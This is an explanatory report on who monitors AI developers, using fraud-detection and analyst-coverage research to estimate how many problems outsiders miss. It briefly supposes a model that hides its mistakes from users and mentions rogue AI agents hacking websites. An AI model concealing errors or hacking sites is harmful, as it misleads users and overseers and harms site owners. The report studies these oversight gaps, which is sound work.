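# Who watches AI developers, and what each watcher is paid to notice

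## Outside monitors, and how the set around AI developers has changed

Outside monitors are people and organisations that examine a company from outside and whose findings can have consequences for it. Stock analysts, credit rating agencies, shareholders, auditors, regulators and journalists monitor companies of every kind. AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They are also monitored by safety evaluators, who test the models or review what a developer claims about their safety. Every monitor looks for some problems and passes over others, largely according to who pays it. The task is to work out what outsiders will notice about a given developer and what they will miss.

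Several AI developers gained new outside monitors during 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June, and Anthropic did so in November. Analysts and public shareholders now watch both companies. Economists have long measured how much ordinary companies disclose, and how many of their problems come to light, when they gain or lose such monitors. Hardly any of that research concerns AI, so this report also has to judge how far it applies to AI developers.

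### Four questions to ask of any monitor

An outside monitor needs a tolerable answer to each of four questions, because a bad answer to one usually makes good answers to the others useless. Can it see only published documents, or also internal records or the models themselves? Can it understand what it sees? Who pays or rewards it, and for finding what? Whom can it tell, and with what consequence for the company?

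Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model hides its mistakes from users. The problem can stay inside the company even with several kinds of people watching. The accounting firm that audits the developer has wide access to internal records, but its staff read ledgers and contracts, and no accounting rule requires them to look at test results. A safety evaluator would understand the results, but sees them only if the developer agrees, and may have promised not to publish. A reporter would publish the results but can't get them unless someone leaks them. An engineer on the project knows the full details but may own shares that would lose value if the news got out.

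Rewards influence what people notice more than one might expect, even when they are looking at the same company in the same months. When Anthropic began the process of listing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* listed five things for investors to follow, including the company's lead over rivals, corporate customers' second thoughts about AI spending, and the timing of the sale. The list also included Anthropic's legal duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, as something that might lead some investors to discount the stock. In October the research firm New Constructs put Anthropic's worth as low as $144 billion, and on the eve of trading a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported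 the two side by side as doubts about the same share sale, though they have almost nothing in common. News briefs are weak evidence of what analysts put in their spreadsheets, but they give an idea of what the audience for a listing wants to hear about.

### The kinds of monitor

Stock analysts work mostly for banks and brokerages, and publish earnings forecasts and ratings on companies' shares. A company's analyst coverage is the number of analysts who regularly do this for its shares. Analysts' clients are fund managers who want to know what the shares will be worth, so a safety problem interests an analyst to the extent that it affects revenue or costs.

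Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P estimate whether a borrower will repay. The borrower normally pays the agency's fee, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Companies also pay the financial auditors who check their accounts and give an opinion on them. Lenders to AI developers have a lot to check. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt when it listed, and had signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years.

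Shareholders can vote, sell or sue. The large ones are mostly institutional investors, meaning funds, pension schemes and insurers that hold shares on other people's behalf. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back cheaper, so they are among the few monitors that profit directly from bad news.

Safety evaluators, such as the research group METR or the British government's AI Security Institute, have the expertise that the financial monitors lack. But the developer generally controls their access, deciding which models they may test and for how long. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

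Regulators can force a company to hand over documents and can punish it, within the limits of the laws they enforce. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exists to protect investors, and its disclosure rules depend largely on whether a fact is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know it. A harm that falls on people other than the company and its investors (an externality) can be large and still not be material if it is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, fine or loss of customers.

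Journalists have no right to see inside a private business, but they can publish what they learn. They depend heavily on employees, who see more than any other monitor and become monitors themselves when they take a problem outside. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a very public message that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Within days, the chief executives of both companies were speaking publicly about safety (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

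Employees also have money at stake. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion after the listing, and staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Employees who keep the rest lose money if a revelation lowers the share price, but those who have sold enough can afford to quit and talk, so the listing could make employees either more or less likely to speak out overall.

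### The listings of 2026

Google has traded on the stock market since 2004, and Meta (then Facebook) since 2012. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI grew as private companies, and a private American company generally doesn't have to publish its accounts. Its investors see figures in confidence, evaluators come by invitation, and the press relies on leaks. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time must file a prospectus (form S-1) with the SEC. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that much of the headline data in Anthropic's prospectus had already come out through leaked drafts and the company's own investor day.

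The first specialised developers to go public were Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu began trading on 8 January 2026, after offering its shares at HK$116.20 (Caixin Global, 2026). Lv (2026), in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, called it the world's first developer of large language models to go public. MiniMax followed the next day. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had not indicated any plans to list at that point, according to Ngui, Wu and Mo (2026) in *MiniMax, China's second 'AI tiger' to go public, soars in Hong Kong*.

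In the United States, SpaceX listed first. Its merger with xAI in February raised its value to $1.25 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and its shares began trading on 12 June. Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026) reported a gain of about 19% that day. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. The public version appeared on 26 October, so for nearly five months the SEC's staff had a document that ordinary investors could not read. On 18 November the company priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had indicated. It also enlarged the sale from 825 million to 980 million shares, according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. At that price Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion.

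| Developer | First trading day | Offer price | Raised from the public offering | Price on the first day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 8 January 2026, Hong Kong | HK$116.20 | HK$4.35 billion | HK$130.60 at the close | Caixin Global; Ngui and colleagues; Lv |
| MiniMax | 9 January 2026, Hong Kong | HK$165 | HK$4.8 billion | HK$294 during trading | Ngui and colleagues |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | 12 June 2026, Nasdaq | $135 | about $75 billion | about $161 at the close | Space Daily |
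| Anthropic | 19 November 2026, Nasdaq | $83 | about $81 billion | $111.50 at the opening | Ortutay; Constantin |

OpenAI is still private, though it submitted its own confidential draft in June, days after Anthropic's announcement (AP, 2026). On 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that with everything happening in safety this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle took Altman to mean the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation, which is plausible but probably not the full explanation. Ma pointed to a series of incidents in which rogue AI agents had hacked websites, and to reporting from June that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 and was watching SpaceX's shares, which had jumped and then tumbled. On 4 November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026).

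A stock listing brings different audiences to different developers. xAI is part of SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so an analyst who covers the company may spend only a small part of the week on its AI models. The same is largely true of Google and Meta, which make most of their money from advertising. Anthropic has one business, and Constantin described it as the first big pure-play AI stock. Analysts who cover it can hardly avoid its models, though they choose what to ask about them.

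More monitors also don't necessarily make decisions safer. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety choices that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business pressure. Anthropic had been public for two days when Tallarita spoke, so he was reasoning from incentives, without a record of the share price to go on. Still, his argument implies that a new monitor can make a company more careful about whatever that monitor measures and less careful about the rest.

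### Why plain comparisons mislead, and what researchers do instead

Stock analysts choose which companies to cover, so comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few is an unreliable way to find out what effect analysts have as monitors. Analysts prefer large companies with heavily traded shares, and companies whose managers talk freely. If companies with twenty analysts disclose more than companies with two, the analysts may have prompted the disclosure, the disclosure may have attracted the analysts, or size may explain both. Adjusting for size helps, but researchers can adjust only for what has been measured, and no database records how willing managers are to talk.

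Safety evaluation has the same flaw in a worse form. A developer that invites evaluators in may be more careful than one that keeps them out, but more of its problems will become public because somebody looked. The number of known problems depends on both how many exist and the detection rate, the share that become known, so readers can't tell from the count alone how many exist.

A natural experiment avoids this difficulty. It is an event that changes one thing for some companies but not others, for reasons unrelated to the companies themselves. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a bank closes its stock research business to save money, and 100 companies each lose an analyst. Other banks cover another 100 companies, similar in size and industry, which lose no analysts. A researcher counts how many forecasts and updates each company publishes in a year beyond what the law requires.

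| Average per company | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that lost an analyst | 8.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Companies that lost none | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Gap between them | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of losing an analyst by taking the change in disclosure at the affected companies and subtracting the change at the others. Disclosure fell from 8.0 to 7.0 at the companies that lost an analyst and rose from 6.0 to 6.5 at the others, so the estimate is (7.0 − 8.0) − (6.5 − 6.0) = −1.5. The 1.0 drop at the affected companies understates the effect, because their disclosure would presumably have risen to 8.5 without the loss. Comparing the groups only in the year after could hide the harm, because the affected companies still published more than the others, 7.0 against 6.5.

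When the data cover many companies and years, researchers usually estimate the same quantity by regression. They model each company's disclosure in a given year as the sum of a fixed level for that company, a change shared by all companies that year, an effect β that applies only once a company has lost its analyst, and random noise. The fixed level accounts for whatever made the company attractive to analysts, as long as it does not change over time. In the example, β is −1.5.

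The estimate assumes that without the closure both groups would have moved in parallel, which nobody can check directly. Researchers test this indirectly by looking at whether the groups rose and fell together in several earlier years, and by rerunning the calculation with a false closure date, which should give an effect near zero. They also need to know why the bank closed its research arm. If it did so because the companies it covered were in decline, the closure was not independent of how those companies were doing, and the estimate is unreliable. The comparison group can also be affected by the closure, for instance if analysts elsewhere drop some of its companies to pick up the ones that lost coverage.

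November 2026 meets almost none of the conditions for an experiment of this kind, with Anthropic as the affected company and OpenAI as the comparison. Both companies chose their own dates, and Altman gave the state of AI safety as a reason for waiting, so the event depends on what the experiment is supposed to measure. The start of the "after" period is also unclear, because the SEC had Anthropic's draft in June, the public had the prospectus in October, and trading started in November. In the middle of that period, Anthropic promised access for evaluators, which could change disclosure by itself. With only one company on each side, no calculation can distinguish an effect from ordinary variation.

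The usable evidence comes from ordinary companies, since there are thousands of them and some have lost a monitor by accident. It does not apply neatly to AI developers, because an event like the bank's closure removes only one of a company's analysts, whereas a stock market listing brings analysts, public shareholders, short sellers and the SEC's reporting rules all at once.

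## Estimating how many problems outsiders miss

Research on ordinary companies can supply a base rate for outside monitoring by showing who exposed their problems in the past and what share nobody exposed. The finance professors Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales have studied both questions, using fraud at large American companies.

### Who exposed the known frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who first brought to light each known case of alleged fraud between 1996 and 2004. The 2007 working paper version credited employees with 19% of cases and auditors with 14%. The figures below come from the October 2009 version, which credits employees with 17% and auditors with 10.5%.

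Dyck and colleagues started with shareholder lawsuits. When a large company's share price drops sharply, specialist law firms almost automatically look for grounds to sue, so a fraud serious enough to move the price rarely surfaces without a suit. A Stanford University database held 2,171 suits for the period, of which 501 concerned American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They dropped the suits that courts dismissed, those that settled for less than $3 million, and some special types in which the company's managers were not the alleged culprits. That left 230, the number in the 2007 version. They later removed 14 more because the managers could not have known, when they made their optimistic statements, that things would turn out badly. The remaining 216 are all alleged frauds, since none of the suits reached a verdict.

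The three professors read about 800 news articles per case to find who had set the exposure of each fraud in motion, which was often not the person the press later called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider who became famous in the affair. A research assistant and at least one of the professors classified each case separately, and a year later the professors classified every case again without looking at the earlier answers. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they chose, so those were probably the dates when the news broke. It is harder to establish where a reporter got the story. They credited the media whenever an article named no other source, so an employee's secret tip to a journalist counts as the journalist's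 discovery. The true share for employees is therefore probably higher than the share they report.

The company's own managers or board revealed 64 of the 216 cases. The other 152 break down as follows, first with every case counted equally and then with each weighted by the resulting fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
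|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, which the law makes responsible for honest accounts, together exposed about one case in six. Banks exposed none, although they lend to these companies and see much of their finances. Industry regulators, such as those for drugs or aviation, exposed twice as many cases as the SEC while mostly looking for something else. The National Bureau of Economic Research (2007), in its summary of the working paper, suggested that knowledge of fraud is so scattered that appointing an official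 to search for it is like sending someone to find a needle in a haystack. People who come across the evidence in their ordinary work don't have to search for it.

### Access, money and reputation

Dyck and colleagues tested what makes someone likely to expose a fraud. For each of the 152 cases, they compared the kind of detector that exposed the fraud with the other nine kinds in the table. Detectors who stood to gain money were 23 percentage points more likely to expose the fraud, and those who stood to gain professionally were 11.5 points more likely. Detectors who had to work from outside the company were 15 points less likely, though this gap faded when larger frauds were given more weight. Outsiders may therefore be willing to investigate when the stakes are high enough.

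These percentages are less reliable than they look because there are only ten kinds of detector, and the researchers decided which incentive each one had. Their "money" group consisted of short sellers and healthcare employees, so the evidence that rewards motivate insiders is only a comparison between healthcare and other industries.

Healthcare is different because of the False Claims Act, under which a private person who reports fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so a healthcare employee has a far better chance of such a reward than, say, a retail employee. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) and 19 of the 135 others (14%). The gap persisted when Dyck and colleagues allowed for regulation and the typical number of management layers in an industry. But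 the healthcare figure is based on only 17 cases, and if employees had exposed three fewer, it would have been 24%.

Paying informants might encourage them to invent things. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this in healthcare, where 13 of 30 suits (43%) failed their tests for a serious case, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) elsewhere. But those were shareholders' suits, so the figures don't measure how many baseless reports employees made to the government.

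Exposing a fraud without a reward usually left an employee worse off. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties substantially changed. More than a third of employee whistleblowers stayed anonymous. The three whistleblowers whose claims under the False Claims Act had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

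Auditors did badly too. Half of those that exposed a client lost the account within months, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client was exposed by another outsider, and they did not win noticeably more business elsewhere. Analysts who spoke up were no more likely to be promoted. Only journalists benefited. Of the 17 whom the researchers could follow, three had moved to a better job within a year and none to a worse one, while 10% of comparable colleagues had moved to a better job and 12% to a worse one.

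The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 in response to Enron and other scandals, changed the incentives to expose fraud. Auditors exposed 7 of the 114 frauds that ended before the Act and 9 of the 38 that ended after it. The Act also protected employees who speak up from dismissal, yet the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. That drop amounts to very few cases, and the auditors' larger share would have reduced everyone else's anyway. Still, there is no sign that job protection alone persuaded more employees to come forward, and it might not have been enough, given what earlier whistleblowers had lost.

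### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

These shares cover only frauds that somebody caught. As Zingales told Fortune (2023), "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught". A kind of detector that accounts for 17% of exposures might have found 17% of all fraud, or 1%.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gets around this problem by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five big American accounting firms. Andersen audited about a fifth of the country's large listed companies, including Enron. Enron's troubles became public in October 2001, and Andersen was finished within a year. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had a strong reason to expose old problems because they would soon be responsible for any false figures they let stand. Short sellers, reporters and the companies' own directors were also searching former Andersen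 clients for the next Enron. Hardly anyone had foreseen this scrutiny, so managers could not have behaved better in anticipation of it.

The researchers took 30 November 2001 as the start of the extra scrutiny. They looked at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 companies with other auditors, and counted only frauds that had begun before that date and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

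The calculation starts from an identity. The share of companies caught (c) equals the share committing fraud (f) multiplied by the detection rate (d). With 1 standing for companies under normal scrutiny and 2 for former Andersen clients:

c₁ = f₁ × d₁ and c₂ = f₂ × d₂

Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives the normal detection rate:

d₁ = (c₁ ÷ c₂) × (f₂ ÷ f₁) × d₂

Only c₁ and c₂ are observable. Dyck and colleagues assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups, which makes f₂ ÷ f₁ equal to 1, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, which makes d₂ equal to 1. What remains is:

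detection rate = share caught under normal scrutiny ÷ share caught under extra scrutiny

The published totals imply that auditors exposed 14 cases of securities fraud among the 2,404 companies (0.58%) and 7 among the 353 (1.98%). Dividing 0.58 by 1.98 gives 0.29, so auditors normally expose about 29% of the securities frauds they could. The researchers' best estimate pools these cases with restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published) and is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

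Dividing the number of known cases by the detection rate gives an estimate of all cases. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies, or about 34 in every 1,000, were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. With an unrounded detection rate of 0.332, that implies 102 companies committing fraud, 68 of which were never caught. The ends of the rate's confidence interval give totals of 75 and 140. This calculation produces the study's headline estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year.

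That last step applies the 0.33, which comes from accounting problems, to the 3.39%, which covers every sort of securities fraud. The 3.39% includes cases like that of the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because it had not told them that its revenue depended on price-fixing. Dyck and colleagues also calculated a rate for securities fraud as a whole, 0.47, which gives a total of 7.2% of companies instead of 10.2%. They preferred 0.33 because a new auditor is unlikely to uncover price-fixing, so the extra scrutiny must have missed some of these cases. This is a fair reason to distrust the 0.47, but it doesn't establish that price-fixing comes to light as often as false accounts do.

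### Why one third is a rough figure

Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate as cautious because d₂ can't be more than 1. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate was 0.27 rather than 0.33, and more fraud stayed hidden than they estimate. There is reason to think the scrutiny missed some frauds, because about a quarter of Andersen's clients followed their old audit partner to a new firm, and that partner had little to gain from finding old errors. Other companies also received more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which narrowed the gap between the groups and made normal detection look better than it was.

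The other assumption could be wrong in the opposite direction. If fraud had been one and a half times as common among Andersen's clients as among other companies, the detection rate would be 0.50, and the researchers would have overstated how much fraud goes undetected. Dyck and colleagues cited evidence in their whistleblower study that the quality of Andersen's audits had declined before Enron. But they also compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, and found significantly more fraud among Andersen's clients on none of them. Four of the measures count misconduct that came to light, which is weak evidence here because a lax auditor could lead to both more fraud and fewer exposures. The other four are statistical scores that flag suspicious patterns in published accounts whether or not anyone has been caught, and Andersen's clients looked no worse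 on those. A large difference in the amount of fraud is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one would be hard to detect.

Small numbers are a bigger problem. Dyck and colleagues recalculated the rates while leaving out one industry at a time. The rates changed most when they left out communications and transport, where Andersen had many clients.

| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Detection rate | Rate without communications and transport |
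|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 59 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| All securities fraud suits | 63 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Excluding one industry doubles the rate for fraud exposed by auditors but barely changes the rate for restatements. However, restatements are the measure furthest from fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales's 2014 draft cites research that classed 73.6% of restatements in one official list as unintentional. The 2023 study filtered out clerical errors, but a new auditor may also restate accounts because it honestly disagrees with the old one. The most dependable of the four numbers therefore measures how often accounts that someone would correct go uncorrected, which is less serious than fraud.

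The headline estimates have also changed over the years. The 2014 draft put the detection rate at 26.7% and had one large company in seven committing fraud. Other methods give much lower detection rates. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) modelled how a chief executive would weigh the gains from misstating earnings against the risk, and estimated a 13.91% chance of detection over five years. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues) estimated that regulators eventually punish only 3.5% of the companies that begin reporting in a way that could be punished. The estimates differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. If a newspaper exposes false accounts and the SEC does nothing, Dyck and colleagues count the case as detected, while Alawadhi and colleagues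 count it as missed.

Detection also depends on who has a reason to look. At companies with less than $750 million in assets, the detection rate for securities fraud suits was 0.29 instead of 0.47, probably because lawyers earn little from suing a small company. The one-third estimate is a reasonable guess only for accounting problems at large listed companies around 2002. For almost anything else, we can safely conclude only that many problems stay hidden even with auditors, analysts and regulators all in place.

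### When the number of reported problems rises

Suppose a company has 30 problems and outsiders find a third of them, so the public hears of 10. The next year, the public hears of 20. The company may now have 60 problems, of which outsiders still find a third, or it may still have 30, of which better monitors find two thirds.

The Andersen study could distinguish better detection from more fraud in three ways. First, all the frauds it counted began before the extra scrutiny, so a new wave of fraud during that period could not explain the exposures. Second, companies with other auditors went through the same economy and the same change in the law, but had exposures only about a third as often. Third, the gap later closed. Between 2004 and 2006 the two groups had similar rates of restatements and SEC cases, as one would expect if the difference came from how hard people were looking. Former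 Andersen clients were still somewhat more likely to face securities suits, but there were only 53 suits and the difference could easily be chance. Former Andersen clients also did not have noticeably fewer exposures in those later years, so the new auditors had not just brought forward discoveries that were due anyway.

The same study shows how easy it is to overlook this distinction. The share of large companies with misreporting that they later corrected rose from 7.2% in 1998–1999 to 18.3% in 2002–2003. Dyck and colleagues divided both figures by the same detection rate, 0.33, and estimated that true misreporting had risen from about 22% of companies to 55%. But the later misreporting came to light after Enron, when auditors everywhere were more alert. If the detection rate had risen to 0.50 by then, the later estimate would be 37%. The long-run average of 41% for misreporting has the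 same weakness.

### What carries over to AI safety

The identity behind the Andersen study holds for any problem that somebody has to find, including dangerous behaviour by AI models. Models are easier to study than companies in one way, because a developer can keep an old model and test it again. If last year's model fails this year's tests as often as the new model does, a rise in reported failures came from changes in the tests.

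The one-third figure does not carry over to AI developers. To calculate it, Dyck and colleagues needed hundreds of companies that had lost the same auditor at once, but there are only a handful of AI developers, and most of them choose their own evaluators. The calculation also required a way to count frauds. Fraud is hard to define, and they could not prove intent in any of their cases, but securities law provides a standard, a false or misleading statement about a material fact, and a lawsuit or a corrected set of accounts leaves a dated public record of the dispute. Accounts also stay on file, so an auditor hired in 2002 could find what was wrong in the 1999 accounts. For AI models, nobody has agreed how often a model must hide its mistakes from users before that counts as a safety failure, and if the developer did not save the conversations, a later evaluator cannot review them.

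Fraud also differs from a model's dangerous tendencies in that insiders nearly always know about it. Dyck and colleagues thought that few frauds could happen without several employees knowing, which helps explain why employees come first in their table. But a model can have a dangerous tendency that no one at the developer has noticed, and then nobody can leak it, however large the reward.

Some safety problems are much closer to fraud. If a developer skips a test but tells the public that it ran the test before releasing a model, the statement is false, the records have a gap and an engineer probably knows. The fraud research is a reasonable starting point for problems like that, and it suggests that outsiders would miss many of them. It provides no base rate for tendencies that nobody has yet discovered.

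## What stock analysts notice, and what changes when they leave

Stock analysts exposed 21 of the 152 frauds whose discovery Dyck and colleagues credited to someone other than the company's managers or board. They may prevent more trouble than they expose, because managers who expect an analyst to go through the accounts have a reason to keep them accurate. Researchers can't count the frauds that analysts prevent, but they have studied what companies do after losing an analyst and found changes in accounts, executive pay, pollution and workplace injuries.

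### How analysts earn their living

An analyst usually covers one or two dozen companies in a single industry. For each one, the analyst projects revenue and profit in a spreadsheet and publishes the forecasts with a rating (buy, neutral or sell, under various names) and a target share price. Brokerages earn little by selling this research directly. Fund managers who find an analyst useful send the brokerage their trading orders, on which it earns commission, or pay a fee for research and phone calls. Many brokerages also ask clients to vote for the analysts they value, and base bonuses partly on the votes.

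Clients want analysts who can get managers on the phone. Managers choose whose calls to return, so an analyst who publishes a harsh note may lose some of that access. Banks also hope to earn fees from the companies their analysts cover. American rules forbid banks from paying analysts for particular deals, but analysts still know which companies the bank would like as clients.

None of this rewards an analyst for noticing harm to people who own no shares. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) assumes that analysts care about cash flow, risk and reputation, and calls any benefit to workers unintended.

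### Analysts who left by accident

In 2010, Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk used mergers between brokerages to find analysts who left for reasons unrelated to the companies they covered. When Paine Webber took over Kidder Peabody at the end of 1994, for example, both firms covered 257 of the same companies, and the merged firm did not need two analysts for each. *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure* (Irani and Oesch, 2013) reports that it kept 83% of Paine Webber's analysts and only 17% of Kidder Peabody's. Whether analysts kept their jobs depended mostly on whether they had worked for the buyer, and little on which companies they covered.

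Irani and Oesch collected 13 brokerage mergers from 1994 to 2005, which affected 1,179 companies. Other researchers use brokerages that closed their research departments because they were unprofitable. Both groups use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at affected companies with the change at unaffected ones over the same period. A typical affected company lost about one analyst. These studies therefore measure the effect of a small loss, and give only indirect evidence about a company that goes from no analysts to fifteen within two weeks, as Anthropic did.

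### More guidance, weaker accounts

Profit and cash seldom match. A company that ships goods in December and receives the money in February records the profit in December, and accountants call the difference between profit and cash flow accruals. Accruals depend on judgement, for instance about how many customers will never pay, so managers can use them to make a year look better than it was. Irani and Oesch estimated what accruals each company would normally have, given its industry, sales growth and equipment, and measured how far the real figure was from that:

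abnormal accruals = |actual accruals − expected accruals|

The vertical bars mean that departures in either direction count. After the mergers, abnormal accruals at the affected companies rose by about 12% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much companies ordinarily differ) relative to the comparison group. This is evidence that the accounts became harder to trust, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because some unusual accruals have honest causes.

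Reporting got worse only at companies whose shareholders had little power over managers, for example because of strong takeover defences. The effect was also weaker at companies that needed to raise money from investors. Anthropic will probably need a great deal of money, given its commitments on computing power, so it has a reason to keep its accounts credible whichever analysts cover it. The result also depended on using the natural experiment, because in a plain comparison of the same companies, those with more analysts had slightly worse reporting.

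A company that loses an analyst may also disclose more. Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues (2013), in *Shaping Liquidity*, studied 43 brokerages that closed their research operations between 2000 and 2008. After losing an analyst, companies that already gave earnings guidance (voluntary forecasts of their own profits) gave more of it, and sooner. Their shares had become harder to trade without moving the price, but this problem largely went away within about a quarter.

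Companies with no history of giving guidance rarely started, and their shares stayed harder to trade. More than 700 of the affected companies had no such history, and only 57 companies gave guidance for the first time in the quarter after losing an analyst. Companies responded when they lost an analyst who served small investors, but not when the analyst had worked only for institutions. Managers seem to have been informing investors who couldn't get the information elsewhere. Anantharaman and Zhang (2012), whom Irani and Oesch cite, also found that companies gave more public guidance after their analyst coverage fell.

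A company can therefore publish more while part of what it publishes becomes less reliable. The two findings may concern different companies, since reporting got worse where shareholders were weak and guidance increased where managers already gave it. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found the extra guidance informative. But anyone who measured openness by counting announcements could have thought a company was improving while its accounts got worse. Similarly, longer safety reports from an AI developer are an improvement only if someone outside the company can check what is in them.

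Losing an analyst also affects what managers do with shareholders' money. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2024) summarises Chen, Harford and Lin (2015), who used the same kind of experiment. After analysts left, chief executives' unexplained pay rose and companies made more acquisitions that destroyed value. Investors also valued the companies' cash less, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it. Earnings management increased too, in line with Irani and Oesch. All of these changes harm shareholders, the people analysts write for.

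### The pressure of a forecast

Analysts also set the targets that managers have to meet. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent per share below the analysts' consensus. A manager who is about to miss by a cent can adjust the accruals or change the business itself, by putting off maintenance, cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Researchers call the second approach real earnings management. It is harder to catch, because an auditor can challenge a doubtful accrual but has no grounds to object when a company postpones a research project.

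*Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management* (Irani and Oesch, 2014) cites a survey of 401 American finance executives in which 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if the company lost some value as a result.

Irani and Oesch returned to the 13 mergers to see whether analysts cause this behaviour. After losing an analyst, companies manipulated accruals more, as in the first study, but distorted their operations less. Most of the change in operations was in discretionary spending, which includes research and development. The effects were stronger at companies with few analysts and at those with profits close to zero, where a small adjustment can turn a loss into a profit. Analysts apparently both discourage companies from manipulating their accounts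 and push some managers to meet forecasts by making cuts that outsiders don't see.

An AI developer's safety work is vulnerable to this kind of cut. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes staff time and computing power now, while any financial benefit comes later and is hard to see. No accounting rule requires a developer to report safety spending separately, so an analyst who reads only the accounts would see lower costs but could not tell what the company had stopped doing.

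### Pollution and injuries

Pollution mostly harms people outside the company, which makes it a better comparison for many AI risks than accounting. American factories in certain industries must report their releases of hazardous chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the reports. Jing and colleagues combined these records with data on 35 brokerage closures and mergers between 1999 and 2011. They count 303 affected companies in their introduction and 254 in their matched sample.

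After losing an analyst, companies released more toxic chemicals than similar companies that had not lost one. Jing and colleagues put the increase at about 13% of a standard deviation. A standard deviation is large here because companies differ enormously in how much they pollute. The average release in the sample was 2.26 million pounds a year, while the median was only 64,000. Their strictest comparison, within the same industry and year, gives a coefficient of 0.361 on the logarithm of emissions, which means emissions were roughly 43% higher than they would otherwise have been (e^0.361 ≈ 1.43). However, the increase came mainly from companies that had polluted little before, so the total amount added may have been modest.

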